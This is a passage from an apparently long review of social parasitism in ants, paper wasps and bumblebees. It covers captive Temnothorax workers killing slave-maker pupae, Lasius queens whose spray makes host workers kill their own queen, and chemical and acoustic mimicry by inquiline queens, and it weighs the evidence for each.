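- **Attack.** They placed a dead ant one centimetre inside the nest and watched for five minutes. Michigan hosts attacked *T. americanus* and *T. duloticus*, which do not live in their area, more than they attacked a stranger of their own species. They attacked the local *T. pilagens* slightly less than such a stranger, though the difference was not statistically significant.
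- **Flight from a single intruder.** They shut a live *T. pilagens* worker into the nest for an hour. A day later, only one of 40 host colonies had moved to the new nest site on offer. More colonies moved after meeting *T. americanus*.
- **Flight during a raid.** Only 14% of the colonies that *T. pilagens* raided evacuated even part of their nest. In an earlier experiment, 62% of *T. longispinosus* colonies had done so when *T. americanus* raided them.

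In the first test, the hosts treated *T. pilagens* much as they treated an unfamiliar ant of their own species, which is still an outsider. This suggests that they fail to recognise the parasite as a slave-maker, a narrower claim than Kleeberg and Foitzik's conclusion that the hosts do not recognise it. The test did not include a dead nestmate, so it cannot show that *T. pilagens* passes for one.

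Their chemical data suggest camouflage. Adult *T. pilagens* workers differed chemically from *T. ambiguus* no more than *T. ambiguus* colonies differed from one another. Parasites from nests with *T. ambiguus* captives also smelled different from those with *T. longispinosus* captives, as expected if they take up compounds from the ants around them. In the later six-species comparison, however, young *T. pilagens* workers were chemically distinct from both hosts. A worker may therefore start with a distinct odour and acquire the host's as she ages, although nobody followed individual ants to check.

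More aggressive *T. ambiguus* colonies lost more workers and saved no more brood, whereas aggression can help colonies that *T. americanus* attacks. *T. pilagens* captured more adults when the host colony had no queen at the end of the raid, whether the raiders had killed her or the colony had never had one. Almost half of the raided colonies had no queen from the start, and queenless colonies are less aggressive. Where more host nests have a queen, peaceful raids may be less common than they were in the laboratory.

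### Pupae that captives kill

After a raid by *T. americanus*, the stolen brood emerge as workers in the parasites' nest and begin to nurse. Achenbach and Foitzik (2009), in *First Evidence for Slave Rebellion*, found that these captives kill two thirds of the parasites' female pupae.

Yong (2009), in *The rebellion of the ant slaves*, describes how they established this. They collected 88 *T. americanus* colonies with captives from the three host species and followed the parasite brood in the laboratory. Nearly all the larvae survived until they pupated. The deaths came afterwards, and they fell very unevenly:

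| Brood | Share of pupae that died |
|---|---|
| *T. americanus* queens | 83% |
| *T. americanus* males | 3% |
| Host pupae in free-living host colonies | 3–10% |

In about 30% of cases, several captives together pulled a pupa apart. In another 53%, they carried the pupa out of the nest chamber and left it to die. The parasites' own workers never attacked a pupa.

The male pupae are a better comparison than host colonies, because free-living workers and captives live under different conditions. Almost all of the male pupae survived, although they lay in the same nests as the female pupae and depended on the same nurses. General neglect, or a nest too disturbed to raise brood, should have killed both sexes.

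Foitzik told Live Science (*Slave Ants Rebel Against Oppressors*) that captives probably cannot tell at first that the larvae belong to another species. Chemical cues on a pupa's surface may reveal that it is foreign, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *When ants stir up a rebellion*. Achenbach and Foitzik compare this with birds that accept a cuckoo's well-matched egg but have evolved to reject the chick.

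If captives simply learn whatever odours surround them, it is puzzling that they kill parasite pupae. A captive emerges in a nest that may already hold these pupae, so she could learn to accept their odour as she does that of the adults. Either she judges brood by a separate standard, or part of her standard formed before her capture. Work on larval memory in *Aphaenogaster senilis* makes the second possibility credible, but nobody has shown it for pupae in *Temnothorax*.

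Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Slave rebellion is widespread in ants* (2012) reports brood killing by *T. longispinosus* captives from West Virginia, New York and Ohio. On average, 45% of the parasite's offspring survived. In New York, 49% of pupae survived, so survival must have been lower in at least one of the other states. These averages aren't directly comparable with the 2009 result, which was for female pupae and captives of three species.

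"Rebellion" is a misleading name if it suggests an organised uprising. *Enslaved ants* (Czechowski and Godzińska, 2014) reviews earlier observations by Alloway and Del Rio Pesado, who saw captives bite adult *T. americanus* workers and drag them from the nest. Some of the parasites lost parts of their legs or antennae. Other captives fed and groomed the same parasites, and a captive that attacked one parasite was friendly towards the rest. In one newly founded colony, the host workers tended the parasite's pupae until they matured, then killed every worker that emerged.

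### How selection could favour the killing

Natural selection favours a trait when it helps its carriers, or relatives that share the relevant genes, leave more offspring. Captive workers have no queen of their own species in the nest and normally leave no offspring, so a captive that kills parasite brood gains nothing herself. Gladstone therefore argued that resistance by captives could not evolve, and the biologist Tobias Pamminger calls captives "an evolutionary dead end" in Discover's *How ant slaves overthrow their masters*.

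Achenbach and Foitzik answer that the captive's relatives may gain. A parasite colony that loses most of its young workers stays small and raids fewer of the surrounding host colonies. If the spared colonies include the captive's kin, genes that favour the killing can spread through them. This is an argument from kin selection. Under Hamilton's rule, a costly act can evolve when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the actor, and *r* is their relatedness compared with that of two random members of the population.

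For a captive, *c* is close to zero because she has almost no reproduction to lose, so even a small benefit to distant relatives could be enough. Her free-living relatives may lose more. They carry the same genes, and if those genes make workers quick to destroy any odd-smelling pupa, a free colony might kill some of its own pupae.

To satisfy the condition on *r*, the colonies within reach of the raiders have to be more closely related to the captives than colonies further away are. Otherwise the trait is not favoured, because sparing nearby colonies also helps unrelated ones that compete with the captives' kin. Achenbach and Foitzik describe the surrounding colonies as related, and the hosts' way of life makes this likely. One *Temnothorax* colony can occupy several nests at once, so a raid on one may leave sisters of the captives living close by. Part of a raided colony may also survive.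 In Kleeberg's raids by *T. americanus*, many *T. longispinosus* colonies evacuated some of their members, and a queen that gets away can start again near the nest that holds her stolen daughters.

The benefit *b* is harder to establish. Parasite nests are very small, as the explanation predicts, but they could be small for other reasons, such as losses during raids. Deaths in laboratory nests also don't show how many raids the killing prevents in a forest. Measuring that would require comparing the number of attacks on host nests around parasite colonies that lose many pupae with the number around colonies that lose few. The strength of selection by the parasite is also uncertain. Achenbach (2009), in *Coevolution in the slavemaking ant Protomognathus americanus and its Temnothorax host species*, notes that earlier studies had given variable results on it.

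The pattern of deaths only partly fits local kin selection. The captives leave males alone, which fits because males do not raid, so killing them would not protect any colony from next summer's attacks. But the captives kill an especially high share of queen pupae. A young queen leaves to take over a host nest of her own, and if she flies far, her death protects colonies that may be unrelated to the captives. Local kin selection would explain this better if new queens usually settle near the nest they came from.

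In some other ants, captives have a chance to reproduce. Czechowski and Godzińska describe 21 field colonies of *Formica sanguinea* to which Czechowski had added pupae of wood ants, which this slave-maker rarely captures. Wood ant queens gained a place in eight colonies, and four permanently became wood ant colonies. Captives of *T. duloticus* sometimes lay eggs beside the parasite queen. In such species, a captive could benefit directly from resisting. So far, no similar benefit is known to explain the deaths in *T. americanus* nests.

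### Other reasons why the pupae might die

Captives may be rejecting a foreign odour as they would in their own nest, where removing a strange pupa probably protects the colony. In a parasite's nest, the same response would kill the parasite's young without any special adaptation to captivity. On this view, the captive makes a mistake when she accepts the larvae, and she corrects it once the pupae provide enough cues for her to recognise them as foreign.

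Evidence that the pupae smell wrong does not distinguish this account from kin selection, because odour could be the cue in both cases. The accounts differ on whether raids by the parasite have made host workers stricter about pupae than they would otherwise be. This can be tested with hosts from places without the slave-maker. If they kill foreign pupae just as readily, a general response would be enough to explain the deaths.

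Hydrocarbons may not be the only cue. Czechowski and Godzińska point to two *Formica* hosts of *Polyergus breviceps* that can reject the parasite's eggs even though the eggs' hydrocarbon profiles may be adapted to the local host. Captives could be sparing male *T. americanus* pupae simply because those pupae differ less from host brood in whatever chemicals the captives detect.

A more basic doubt is that the killing may be an effect of laboratory conditions. When Czechowski and Godzińska wrote their review, all observations of captives killing parasite brood came from laboratory colonies. James Trager, who studied *Polyergus* for many years, saw colonies persist for years in the field, but when he brought them indoors, the *Formica* workers almost always stopped rearing parasite brood and began to attack the adult parasites. In two laboratory colonies kept by Trager and King, the workers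 killed the parasite queen. Captivity could provoke *Temnothorax* workers in a similar way, but the effect would have to be selective, because the larvae and male pupae survived.

Hunger explains the killing less well. Starving mixed colonies of *F. sanguinea* and wood ants ate their youngest brood first, regardless of species. But *T. americanus* captives spare the larvae, kill the older brood and leave many of the bodies uneaten outside the nest chamber.

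The differences between sites also have more than one possible explanation. Hosts under heavier attack may have evolved a stronger tendency to kill parasite pupae. But Brandt and colleagues found that the parasite's chemical adaptation to its hosts also varies between populations, so captives in one forest may kill more pupae because the local parasites match them less well. Swapping pupae between sites would help to distinguish these explanations. The parasite's odour would be the likelier cause if survival depended on where the pupae came from, and a difference in the hosts would be likelier if it depended on where the captives came from.

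## Lasius queens that make workers kill their own mother

Queens of *Lasius orientalis* and *L. umbratus* are temporary social parasites that invade the colonies of two other *Lasius* species. The host workers kill their own queen after the invader sprays her with fluid, and then they raise the invader's offspring. Taku Shimada, Yuji Tanaka and Keizo Takasuka described these takeovers in *Current Biology* in November 2025.

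Many parasites kill the host queen themselves. Amazon ant queens bite her to death, and *Frequent Queen Replacement and Presence of Unrelated Queens in Colonies* mentions others that sting, throttle or behead her. Earlier reports hinted that some *Lasius* parasites work differently. Weisberger, in *Scientists uncover an ant assassination scheme*, cites reports that *L. niger* workers killed their own queen after an *L. umbratus* queen entered the nest, but nobody knew what made them do it.

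### Two takeovers in captivity

Shimada and Tanaka are ant enthusiasts who made the observations at home. About 20 years ago, Shimada first saw host workers kill their queen after an *L. umbratus* intrusion. In 2021 he described a takeover by *L. orientalis* on his blog. Three years later Takasuka, an ecologist who studies wasps that manipulate spiders, found the post and offered to help publish the observation. Gizmodo's *This Parasitic Ant Uses Mystery Goo to Turn Colonies Against Their Queen* reports that Takasuka and colleagues replicated the experiments in the laboratory. But Takasuka says in an interview in *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius* (Myrmecological News Blog, 2026) that he carried out none of the experiments or observations himself.

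Takasuka's university published the main figures in a Japanese release, *社会寄生性ケアリ 2 種はホストワーカーに実母である女王の殺害を強要する* (Kyushu University, 2025), and an English one, *Parasitic matricide, ants chemically compel host workers to kill their own queen* (Kyushu University, 2025). Shimada and Tanaka each collected a newly mated parasite queen and shut her in overnight with a few host workers and cocoons. Each then let the queen into a chamber connected to an established host colony, and she walked into the colony unaided.

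Most of the workers ignored the *L. orientalis* queen. Some fed her mouth to mouth, and she flicked away the few that attacked. After some hours she reached the host queen, bent her abdomen forward, sprayed the host queen and quickly withdrew. The workers began to attack their mother, and the parasite came back to spray her again.

Most of the table's figures come from the two releases. The time until the *L. japonicus* queen's death comes from Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide*, and the date of the first *L. orientalis* eggs comes from Tomma's *Watch an invading queen ant trick workers into killing their mother* (2025).

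| | *L. orientalis* in an *L. flavus* colony | *L. umbratus* in an *L. japonicus* colony |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Shimada | Tanaka |
| Takeovers described | 1 | 1 |
| Sprays | 15, within 20 hours of the first | 2 |
| Death of the host queen | After four days | After about half a day |
| Parasite's first eggs | About 10 days after the killing | Soon after the killing; no date given |

Science News reports 16 sprays for *L. orientalis*, perhaps because it counts the first one separately. The accounts also differ on how fast the *L. flavus* workers turned on their queen. In Kyushu University's English release, the repeated sprays slowly agitated the workers, while in the Japanese one, the workers attacked fiercely from the first spray. In both releases, the attacks grew worse with each spray, and the workers finally cut their queen's body apart.

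The workers in both colonies then reared the parasite's brood. According to Tomma, about 300 of the *L. orientalis* queen's offspring had hatched after three months, and after about a year the colony had about 3,000 *L. orientalis* workers and no *L. flavus*.

One takeover per species is too few to tell whether *L. umbratus* generally needs fewer sprays or this *L. japonicus* colony was just quicker to attack. The releases do not include the number of other attempts, so the success rate is also unknown. Christine Johnson, a behavioural ecologist at the American Museum of Natural History, cautioned in Science News that workers may accept an invading queen without adopting her young. The workers in these two colonies did adopt the young, but wild colonies may do so less often.

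### Getting a member's odour

The parasite needs the host's odour before she enters the colony, because workers guard their queen closely and would attack a stranger on the way to her. Takasuka says the night with host workers and cocoons gave the parasite chemical camouflage. She then walked through the colony almost unmolested, which fits this explanation, but a comparison with queens that had spent the night alone would show how much the odour contributed. Takasuka says queens without that night among the hosts would fail.

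Other observations suggest that parasites do something similar in the wild. Daniel Kronauer, an ant biologist at Rockefeller University, told Live Science in *Nothing but a nightmare* that parasite queens sometimes chew on host workers outside the nest and groom themselves with the workers' chemicals. Tanaka's *L. umbratus* queen seized a worker in her mandibles and rubbed it over her body. *Initial parasitic behaviour of the temporary social parasitic ant Polyrhachis lamellidens* reports that in this species, from another genus, the newly mated queen mounts workers of her host, *Camponotus japonicus*, and rubs their whole bodies before she invades. It is still unknown how *L. orientalis* gets the odour in the wild, and a queen kept overnight in a small box with workers and cocoons may pick up more of it than she normally would.

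Smelling like a worker can explain why the colony lets the parasite in, but it is less clear why the workers then treat her as a queen. An Amazon ant queen probably picks up the odour she needs from the host queen she kills, but the *Lasius* parasite leaves the killing to the workers and stays away for much of it. Shimada's blog post, which Gizmodo quotes in translation, describes both queens surrounded by workers a few hours into the takeover, with the workers chewing on their mother while treating the parasite as their leader. So the workers seem to have treated her as a queen before the old queen was dead. Her own fertility signals may have helped, or she may have picked up some of the host queen's odour when she came close to spray. Later, the workers probably keep accepting her because they crawl over her constantly, which gives her the general smell of the nest.

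### Marking the true queen as an enemy

Camouflage gets the workers to accept the invading queen. Her spray then makes them attack their own queen by changing that queen's odour so it no longer matches their template, which doesn't have to change. Workers with a lower tolerance for strange odours might catch more invaders at the entrance, but they might also attack a sprayed queen sooner.

The spray is also risky for the intruder. Gizmodo quotes Shimada as saying that it exposed her to attack and that some workers bit her. In The Debrief's *Watch as this parasitic ant queen deploys a chemical weapon* (2025), Takasuka says the intruder retreats quickly because workers that smelled the fluid on her would attack her as well.

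Kyushu University attributes the host queen's death to her workers rather than to poison in the fluid, because the workers' attacks intensified with each spray. The workers tore her apart, but the fluid could have weakened her first. Spraying a queen and then keeping her away from her workers would show whether she survives the fluid alone.

### What is in the fluid

The researchers have not analysed the fluid that the parasite sprays. "My guess is that it was formic acid," Takasuka said in Michigan Public's *Why some ant colonies get tricked into killing their own queens* (2025).

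It is a reasonable guess, because the fluid smelled of formic acid and *Lasius* belongs to the Formicinae, a subfamily of stingless ants that spray venom from an opening at the tip of the abdomen. According to *The Biochemical Toxin Arsenal from Ant Venoms*, formic acid is the main component of these venoms and presumably occurs in all Formicinae, although the venom can also contain acetic acid. But the abdomen also holds other glands, including the Dufour's gland that *Polyergus* queens use during a takeover. A parasite could release a second secretion along with the acid, and a human observer might smell only the acid.

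Takasuka has proposed testing whether synthetic formic acid is enough to provoke the killing. In the 2026 interview he reported no such test and said he would not run further experiments himself, though he would help enthusiasts publish new discoveries. No chemical analysis or independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### Does the spray hide her odour or add an alarm?

Takasuka has given two explanations for the attack. He told Live Science that the acid wipes out the queen's odour, which would leave the workers unable to recognise her. In Kyushu University's English release, he says that formic acid is a danger signal shared by host and parasite because they belong to the same genus, and that workers see a queen covered in it as a threat to the colony. Kronauer favours the second, alarm explanation. Ants under attack often spray formic acid at an intruder, which alerts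 other workers, so a queen who reeks of it smells like an intruder.

If workers react only to foreign or excessive odours, hiding the queen's own odour should not be enough to provoke an attack. They might be as indifferent to her as they are to a newly emerged adult.

The hiding explanation may survive this objection, because ant workers sometimes kill a lone queen at the end of her fertile life, as Weisberger notes, and they may judge her fertility partly by smell. If the fluid covered the compounds that mark a fertile queen, it might set off the same response. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that *L. flavus* or *L. japonicus* workers kill failing queens in this way.

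Work with a related acid gives some support to the alarm explanation. *The Effects of Ethanol and Acetic acid on Behaviour of Extranidal Workers* describes earlier work in which researchers put acetic acid on a tray of sugar where *L. niger* workers were feeding. Most of the ants scattered, but some adopted a threatening posture and attacked one another, and more workers arrived within minutes. So a simple acid can make nestmates fight with no parasite present. But acetic acid is a different compound, and it made workers attack each other, whereas the *L. flavus* workers concentrated their attacks on their queen.

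Shimada found it strange that the workers did not attack each other. Those near the queen were presumably hit by the fluid too, so they should have been in danger if it marks any ant that carries it. They may have received much less of it, since the parasite aims at the queen. Or the fluid may provoke an attack only in combination with something in a queen's own odour. The bites the parasite suffered after spraying fit either explanation, because she is also a queen.

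The timing is hard to explain if the alarm depends on formic acid alone. The acid evaporates, so its smell should fade, which could be why *L. orientalis* sprays repeatedly. But the reported sprays happened within 20 hours, and the host queen lived for four days. The workers may have kept the alarm going by spraying her with their own acid, or her wounds may have kept them attacking after the original smell had gone.

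### An experiment that would decide

To test the explanations, experimenters would need to separate the loss of the queen's odour from the addition of the fluid. They could wash freshly killed queens in solvent to remove their odour and compare them with unwashed ones. Putting the fluid on small glass dummies, like those earlier researchers used to test nestmate odours, would show whether it provokes an attack when there is no queen to recognise.

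| Treatment | If the fluid hides the queen's odour | If the fluid is an alarm cue |
|---|---|---|
| Dead host queen, washed, no fluid | Workers attack her | Workers do not attack her |
| Live host queen, fluid, then a new coat of her own colony's queen odour | Attacks drop | Attacks continue |
| Glass dummy with fluid and no ant odour | Workers treat it like a clean dummy | Workers attack it more than a clean dummy |

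The live-queen test is probably the most informative because it is close to natural conditions. It would need a control in which the queen gets the fluid and then only the solvent that carries the odour, in case the second coat dilutes the fluid. If workers attacked only when both the fluid and a queen's odour were present, neither simple explanation would be right, and it would make sense that Shimada's workers were unharmed.

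Each test should use both the parasite's own fluid and synthetic formic acid. A difference between their effects would suggest that another ingredient in the fluid matters. The dose also matters, because a strong acid might drive workers off or kill them regardless of any role it has as a signal. In one laboratory test, exposure to acetic acid killed every *L. niger* worker within an hour. Experimenters would therefore have to measure how much fluid a parasite sprays before imitating it. They would also need many colonies, since differences between colonies could easily hide the effect in a handful of trials.

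### Why the tactic might evolve

A parasite that gets the workers to kill their queen avoids fighting a larger or better-defended opponent, and Takasuka and Christine Johnson suggest that this lowers her risk. But she still has to reach the queen, and the workers may bite her after she sprays. The advantage is plausible, but nobody has compared how often parasites survive when they use the workers and when they kill the queen themselves.

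The killing appears only to harm the host workers, though in other ants workers can benefit from killing their queen. Giehr and Heinze (2021), in *Queen execution in a monogynous ant*, report that *Temnothorax* workers expelled or killed their queen shortly after hibernation with no parasite involved. Their colonies then had fewer workers and less brood, but the workers eventually gained by producing sons from their own unfertilised eggs over several years. Orphaned *Lasius* workers might conceivably lay a few such eggs too, slightly reducing their loss, but they spend the rest of their lives rearing the parasite's young. Kyushu University calls the killing an extended phenotype, Richard Dawkins's term for an effect of an animal's genes outside its own body. On this view, the parasite's genes produce the spray and, through it, the workers' attack.

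*L. orientalis* and *L. umbratus* belong to separate lineages within *Lasius*, and temporary parasitism probably arose independently in each. Takasuka concludes that the spraying also evolved twice. One clear case in each species shows that both can do it, but is little evidence of how consistently they do. The method of killing the host queen may also change easily within a lineage, because *L. reginae*, a parasite from the same group as *L. umbratus*, throttles her directly.

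Parasites may not need formic acid to make workers kill their mother. According to The Debrief, *Monomorium santschii* and *Tetramorium atratulum*, which belong to ant subfamilies that lack it, appear to achieve similar results with other secretions. If so, hosts could be vulnerable to quite different chemicals, and finding what those chemicals have in common might show more about why the workers attack than studying formic acid alone.

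## Inquiline queens that live beside the host queen

Unlike the *Lasius* parasites, many inquiline ants leave the host queen alive and producing workers, while most or all of their own eggs develop into males and new queens. Most inquiline species have lost their worker caste.

The parasite lives beside the host queen, among workers that touch both and might notice a difference. But new host workers keep emerging around the parasite and, as in an ageing *Polyergus* colony, they can learn her odour along with the colony's other odours.

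### A leaf-cutting ant with little to recognise

*Acromyrmex insinuator* lives in the nests of its sister species *A. echinatior*, a leaf-cutting ant of Panama that grows a fungus for food. In *Queens of the inquiline social parasite Acromyrmex insinuator can join nest-founding queens*, Howe, Schiøtt and Boomsma (2021) describe *A. insinuator* as a fairly young parasite in a transitional state. It has lost the large workers that forage but still produces small ones, which may nurse parasite brood or help suppress the host's reproduction.

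The host queen survives the invasion, but her colony may die out. In the laboratory, parasite queens eventually stop her from laying eggs, though this can take years, and the large foragers are then not replaced when they die. The parasites raise one big brood of males and queens, which exhausts the fungus garden, and the colony collapses at about the time the brood flies off. Howe and colleagues think the two species may reproduce side by side for several years in large field colonies with many gardens.

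A nest often holds several parasite queens, which may exploit one another as well as the host. In *Reproductive competition between polygynous parasite queens in ant colonies*, Larsen, Della Lucia and colleagues genotyped 122 winged males and found that one parasite queen had produced most of the reproductive offspring. They interpret this as cheating, in which one queen relies on small workers produced by another. The male genotypes show only that reproduction was unequal. Cheating would also require the other queen to produce more than her share of the workers.

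The small workers carry little of the usual colony odour. Lambardi, Dani and colleagues (2007), in *Chemical mimicry in an incipient leaf-cutting ant social parasite*, found fewer hydrocarbons on them overall, and very little of the compounds with 29 to 35 carbon atoms that make up a normal profile in these ants. Instead, the parasites had large quantities of unusually heavy compounds with 43 to 45 carbon atoms. These hardly evaporate, so they are probably hard to smell, and Lambardi and colleagues suggest that they blur any remaining recognition cues. Host workers reacted to the intruders as expected if the parasites were chemically insignificant, which counts against the mimicry in the paper's title.

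In *Integration strategies of a leaf-cutting ant social parasite*, Nehring, Dani and colleagues (2015) found more straight-chain alkanes on parasite queens than on host queens. The extra alkanes would give workers little to judge a parasite queen by. The parasite queens' chemical profiles also seemed specific to the colony they lived in, which suggests they had picked up some of its odour.

Nehring and colleagues then moved parasite queens into host colonies where they had never lived. The workers attacked the parasites at first and later accepted them, but always killed queens of their own species, *A. echinatior*, from other colonies, probably because those queens carried a full set of recognition compounds in another colony's proportions. The attacks on the parasites show that workers could detect them, possibly by the odour the parasites had acquired in their previous colony.

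Nehring's group and Larsen's group both found that colonies already containing parasites accepted new parasite queens more readily. The workers may have learned the parasite species' smell from the parasites already living there. Alternatively, some colonies may be more tolerant to begin with, which would explain how the first parasite got in. Dividing an unparasitised colony in two and adding a parasite queen to one half would help separate these explanations, because both halves would start out equally tolerant.

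Some queens may avoid the workers' odour check. At one site, Howe and colleagues found a parasite queen in each of three nests, out of 56 that otherwise contained only a founding host queen and a small fungus garden. The founding queen leaves her nest unguarded while she forages, and any workers she later rears would grow up with the parasite already there. In the laboratory, the paired queens touched antennae and seemed to groom each other. When an intruder entered, the host queen chased and bit it, while the parasite mostly ignored it. All three nests died within two weeks of their move from Panama to Copenhagen. It is unclear whether joining a founding queen is a regular strategy or a mistake by parasite queens that found no mature colony.

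### A parasite that resembles the host queen

*Myrmica karavajevi* is a rare ant with no workers. Biologists have found it at scattered sites in nearly 20 European countries, mostly in nests of *Myrmica scabrinodis*. *The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms* (Casacci, Barbero and colleagues, 2021) examines the parasite's odour, its sounds and how host workers treat its pupae, using parasitised colonies collected in Kraków, Poland.

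The chemical comparison used hydrocarbons from seven queens of each species, seven host workers and five males of each species, all from three colonies. Both kinds of queen carried all 45 compounds identified. A statistical model then assigned each ant to a group based on the concentrations on its body. It was right for 98–100% of host workers and of males of both species, but it mistook parasite queens for host queens in 27% of cases and host queens for parasite queens in 8%.

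Casacci and colleagues write in the abstract that the parasites "perfectly imitated" the host queens' profiles, but the model classified most of the queens correctly by species. In the discussion, they describe only a partial overlap. They also add the error rates for the two species to get a combined rate of 35%. Because there were seven queens of each species, the average of about 18% is a fairer measure.

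Workers may not notice every difference that a statistical model detects, and the study did not test how they respond to the odour alone. The study therefore shows a chemical resemblance that probably helps the parasite, but not how much her acceptance depends on it. Some of the resemblance may be inherited, since the two species belong to the same branch of *Myrmica*.

### Does she make the odour or acquire it?

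Casacci and colleagues had too few nests and queens to isolate parasites from their hosts, the usual test, so they relied on two indirect clues.

Parasite queens resembled host queens from other colonies about as closely as those from their own. If the parasites took their odour from the ants around them, they should match their own colony best, so this result favours mimicry. But the comparison used seven queens of each species from three colonies, and could easily have missed a modest difference.

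The other argument is based on body size. A parasite queen has about 41 square millimetres of body surface, and a host queen has about 85. Both carried similar amounts of hydrocarbon per square millimetre, and Casacci and colleagues doubt that a parasite could get that much by contact or feeding. The argument is hard to follow, because the same density on half the surface means only half as much hydrocarbon. It would be more convincing if host workers, which are about the parasite's size, had the same contact with the colony but carried much less hydrocarbon per square millimetre.

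If she does make a general queen odour herself, it is unclear how she passes a check that normally depends on differences between colonies. Workers that emerged after she arrived could have learned her odour. Straight-chain alkanes may also help. One with 23 carbon atoms made up about 16% of the parasite queens' profile, and a methyl-branched relative made up about 8%. Casacci and colleagues point to earlier work on *M. scabrinodis* ants infected with a fungus. The infected ants had more of the straight-chain compound and less of the branched one than uninfected ants did, and other ants attacked them less.

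### A queen's sound

*Myrmica* ants also communicate by stridulation, rubbing a scraper across a finely ridged plate between the waist and the abdomen. The sound and vibration differ between queens and workers. Casacci and colleagues recorded five queens of each species and seven host workers. The parasites' signals differed measurably from those of both host castes but were closer to the host queens'. They were as loud as the host queens' signals but had a higher peak frequency, perhaps because the ridges on the parasite's plate are closer together.

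The researchers put groups of ten host workers in small arenas with a speaker under a thin layer of damp soil. Each group heard sounds from a host queen, a host worker or a parasite queen, or else white noise, and the researchers counted its reactions for ten minutes. They ran the experiment nine times with fresh ants from three colonies, using 360 workers in all.

When the speaker played ant sounds, workers approached it and walked over it, touched it with their antennae or stayed on it. None of the sounds provoked an attack, and only white noise made workers turn away. Workers responded most strongly to the two kinds of queen sound, with no significant difference between them. Nine runs may be too few to detect a small difference, but workers clearly gave the parasite's recording about as much attention as the host queen's.

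Workers also favor the parasite's young. In another test, Casacci and colleagues placed nine workers with three host worker pupae, three host queen pupae and three parasite queen pupae, then shone a bright light on them to make the workers carry the pupae into a dark chamber. Over nine runs with 81 pupae in total, the workers tended to rescue the parasites first, then the host queens, and the host workers last. The difference between parasites and host queens was clear in the order of rescue but not in the time rescue took.

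Easier handling might explain part of that lead, since parasite pupae are about the size of host workers and smaller than host queen pupae. Size cannot explain why the workers left their own worker pupae until last, but those pupae were also more developed. The experiment did not identify the cue the workers used, and it is still unknown whether they give adult parasite queens the same priority.

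### Why copying a second signal can help

A parasite that copies the host queen's odour may still benefit from copying her sound, because the two signals do different jobs. Workers use colony odour to tell whether an ant is a member, and *Myrmica* workers use stridulation to tell her rank. An intruder that passes the odour check might still receive only the care given to a worker, and sounding like a queen could get her more attention and protection. Her odour already resembles a queen's, but workers have to be very close to smell it, whereas the playback drew them to a speaker whose smell they could not have mistaken for an ant's.

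If workers combine what they smell with what they hear, a convincing queen sound could also make them more tolerant of small flaws in a parasite's odour. The 2021 experiments cannot show this, because the workers heard the recordings without meeting a queen. Testing it would require presenting workers with dummies that have different combinations of odour and sound, or silencing live parasite queens and checking whether workers still care for them.

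A second check makes the host more secure only if intruders that pass the first often fail the second. *M. karavajevi* queens that pass the first may rarely fail the second, because they belong to the same genus as their host and already have a similar sound-producing organ. Neither signal requires anything that only a real queen of the colony could have. Casacci and colleagues cite earlier work on *Maculinea* butterflies, whose caterpillars and pupae live in *Myrmica* nests and imitate the sounds of queens, so even species that aren't closely related to the host can copy the sound.

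### Paper wasps that change their odour

Paper wasps show more clearly how a parasite's odour can change after she moves in. Some parasitic species live much like inquiline ants, producing no workers and leaving the host foundress, the female that built the nest, alive. In Lorenzi (2021), *Chemically Insignificant Social Parasites Exhibit More Anti-Dehydration Behaviors than Their Hosts*, the parasite *Polistes atrimandibularis* enters nests of *P. biglumis* in June, before the host's first brood emerges. She does not use force, although the host often attacks her. She then stops the host foundress from producing brood and makes her work. A related parasite, *P. sulcifer*, invades aggressively. Parasites in this group later acquire the chemical profile of a dominant host female.

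Before invading the host nest, *P. atrimandibularis* carries about 20% as much hydrocarbon as her host. Afterwards, her profile gradually changes to match the host's as she loses straight-chain alkanes and alkenes and gains longer, branched compounds. The total amount stays low until brood rearing ends in late summer. She is therefore disguised both because her odour comes to resemble the host's and because there is less of it for the host to detect.

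*Cleptoparasites, social parasites and a common host* (Uboni, Bagnères and colleagues, 2012) compared this wasp with a velvet ant, a wingless wasp that sneaks into the same nests to steal food. Before entering, both had few recognition compounds and neither resembled the host. Only the parasite that stayed in the nest took on a host-like profile. This suggests that a faint odour is enough for a visit, but living with the colony requires a closer match.

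The hosts may also change. *Nest signature changes throughout colony cycle and after social parasite invasion* describes how foundresses stroke their abdomens over the paper nest, probably leaving their own hydrocarbons on it, and how wasps later recognise the nest by its odour.

The paper-wasp experiment described earlier suggested that young workers can learn a usurper's odour from a nest she has marked. *P. biglumis* workers emerge with both their mother and the parasite on the nest, so they could plausibly form a template that covers both species. The earlier experiment makes this likely but does not prove it, because the usurper had marked over the foundress's odour instead of living beside her. The template might not need to be very broad, since the first workers emerge in July, when the parasite's odour has already begun to change. A better test would offer unfamiliar parasites and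 unfamiliar host females to workers from parasitised and unparasitised nests. Workers with a broader template should tolerate the parasites more without becoming equally tolerant of every stranger.

### The cost of a thin coat

A thin coat of wax probably puts parasitic paper wasps at greater risk of drying out than it does most inquiline ants, whose nests are usually underground. *P. biglumis* builds open nests on sunny rocks, where the temperature can exceed 40 °C.

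Lorenzi looked for signs that the parasites avoid water loss. She compared each parasite with the host foundress on the same nest, using 89 hours of video from 45 parasitised colonies, some in the Alps and others more than 600 kilometres away in the Apennines. The parasites were less active than the foundresses and spent more time at the nest. They rested more often on its shaded back than on its sunny front, and they gave liquid to the host foundress less often than they received it from her.

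A dominant wasp would be expected to do little and receive more food than she gives, whatever her coat is like. But dominant paper wasps usually rest at the front of the nest, so the parasites' preference for shade is the best evidence that they are saving water. However, the paper gives the same statistical values for the shade and feeding results, which come from different kinds of model. One set is probably a copying error, but it is hard to know which.

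Even if the shade result is correct, it is only a correlation. Resting behind the nest might also keep a parasite away from hosts that could still detect her. A stronger test would be to measure water loss directly, or to add hydrocarbons to parasites and see whether they return to the sun. Lorenzi avoided such experiments because the wasps are rare. Her study also doesn't establish how much water the parasites lose, since a thicker cuticle may make up for some of the missing wax.

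## Cuckoo bumblebees: disguise, repellents and force

Bumblebee colonies, like those of paper wasps, last a single season, so a parasite has a few months at most to enter one and have her young reared. Cuckoo bumblebees (subgenus *Psithyrus*) do this using disguise, repellent chemicals and fighting, in combinations that differ between species.

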